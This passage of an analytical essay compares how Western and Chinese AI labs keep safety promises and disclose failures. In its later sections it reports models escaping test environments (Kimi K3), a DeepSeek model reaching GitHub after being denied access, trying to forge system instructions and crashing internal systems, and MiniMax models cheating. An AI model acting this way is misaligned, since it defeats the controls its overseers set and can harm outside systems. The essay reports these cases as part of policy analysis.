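These steps resemble OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra. They would not appear on a list of kept promises, just as Chinese failures do not appear on a list of broken ones. The motives are mixed. One analyst told the reporters that Beijing increasingly regards cyber abilities as strategic assets, and a government may keep such an asset at home for reasons other than safety. Whatever the motive, the public outside China gets a less dangerous model.

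### The critics' answer

Critics accused of judging Western labs by promises Chinese labs never made can reasonably reply that advocates of the safer-hands claim brought up those promises first. Anthropic, for example, treated the small number of Chinese labs with published safety evaluations as a sign of weaker practice. An advocate who counts published tests and frameworks in the West's favour also has to count the late, empty or ignored ones against it.

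In the invented example, someone who believed all of Company A's promises would credit it with ten precautions, but it actually takes seven, and Company B takes two. The comparison would reverse only if A took fewer precautions than B. So the critics are right that broken promises make the Western advantage smaller than the companies advertise, but they still need evidence about Chinese labs to show that it has disappeared.

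The reply works best against arguments about the future. Aschenbrenner and Amodei expect a Western leader to use part of its lead to work on safety. The clearest evidence that it would was a set of pledges to pause, which the companies then weakened. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that democracies should keep their lead as large as possible, to have "the breathing room we need in order to pace effectively". In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington who favoured this approach how large a lead would be enough. None had a clear answer, and she concluded from American policy that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better".

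That makes the expected slowdown almost impossible to check. If nobody states how large the lead must be, a company or government can always say that it isn't large enough yet. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of development.

But the same doubt applies to a Chinese company in the lead. None of the three Chinese companies in the Index has published a framework setting out when it would stop, and Tang Jie of Z.ai has said the company's goal is superintelligence and AI that improves itself. The weakened Western pledges remove a reason to expect restraint from the West without giving any reason to expect more of it from China.

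### Whether being caught shows accountability

Defenders of Western labs can also argue that the lapses on the critics' list are public because Western companies disclose their failures, employees speak out and reporters investigate. If so, a country with fewer known lapses may just be better at hiding them.

There is good evidence for part of this. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their cyber incidents in 2026 although no comprehensive federal law required it. Chinese rules of 2025 require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, not to the public. Z.ai publicly listed software flaws that GLM-5.3 had identified, but the list later disappeared from its website, where the company now says it will publish future findings through state databases.

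Chinese labs had disclosed no case in which a model broke out of a properly secured test environment or attacked an outside company, and Colville knew of no outside tester who had found one. Ding and Anderson later reported that Kimi K3 had broken out of a UK AISI test environment, though it did not try to breach other companies' websites. A developer's silence is therefore weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong. Kendra Schaefer, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, expects secrecy to continue after a major incident. China's handling of COVID-19 suggests that it would withhold the details, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. That forecast is about the government, but a company willing to disclose an incident may have little choice.

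However, a comparison of developers' own practice should give a company credit only for what it discloses itself, such as xAI's failing honesty scores or Anthropic's admission about its missing biological filters. Other lapses became public through someone else. Hugging Face told the public about the July attack before OpenAI did, Australian officials disclosed the intrusion into their health portal, and employees revealed the one-week test of GPT-4o. Credit for those disclosures belongs mainly to the victims, the officials and the staff.

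Disclosure in the West makes correction possible but doesn't guarantee it, because accountability also requires somebody who can make the company change. OpenAI cut its frontier training off from the internet after its second incident. But xAI later responded to its published failures by removing the limits, and California has announced no penalty for any of the alleged violations of SB 53.

Openness is not exclusively Western either. Colville found DeepSeek the most forthcoming of the Chinese labs. DeepSeek reported that a model had reached the code-sharing site GitHub through other channels after being denied access, had tried to forge official system instructions and had brought down internal systems. Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems in early testing. MiniMax was candid about some forms of cheating by its models but silent on whether they had tried to escape their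 test environments. Counting only admitted failures would therefore put DeepSeek at the top of the list, while MiniMax's silence would not count as a broken promise.
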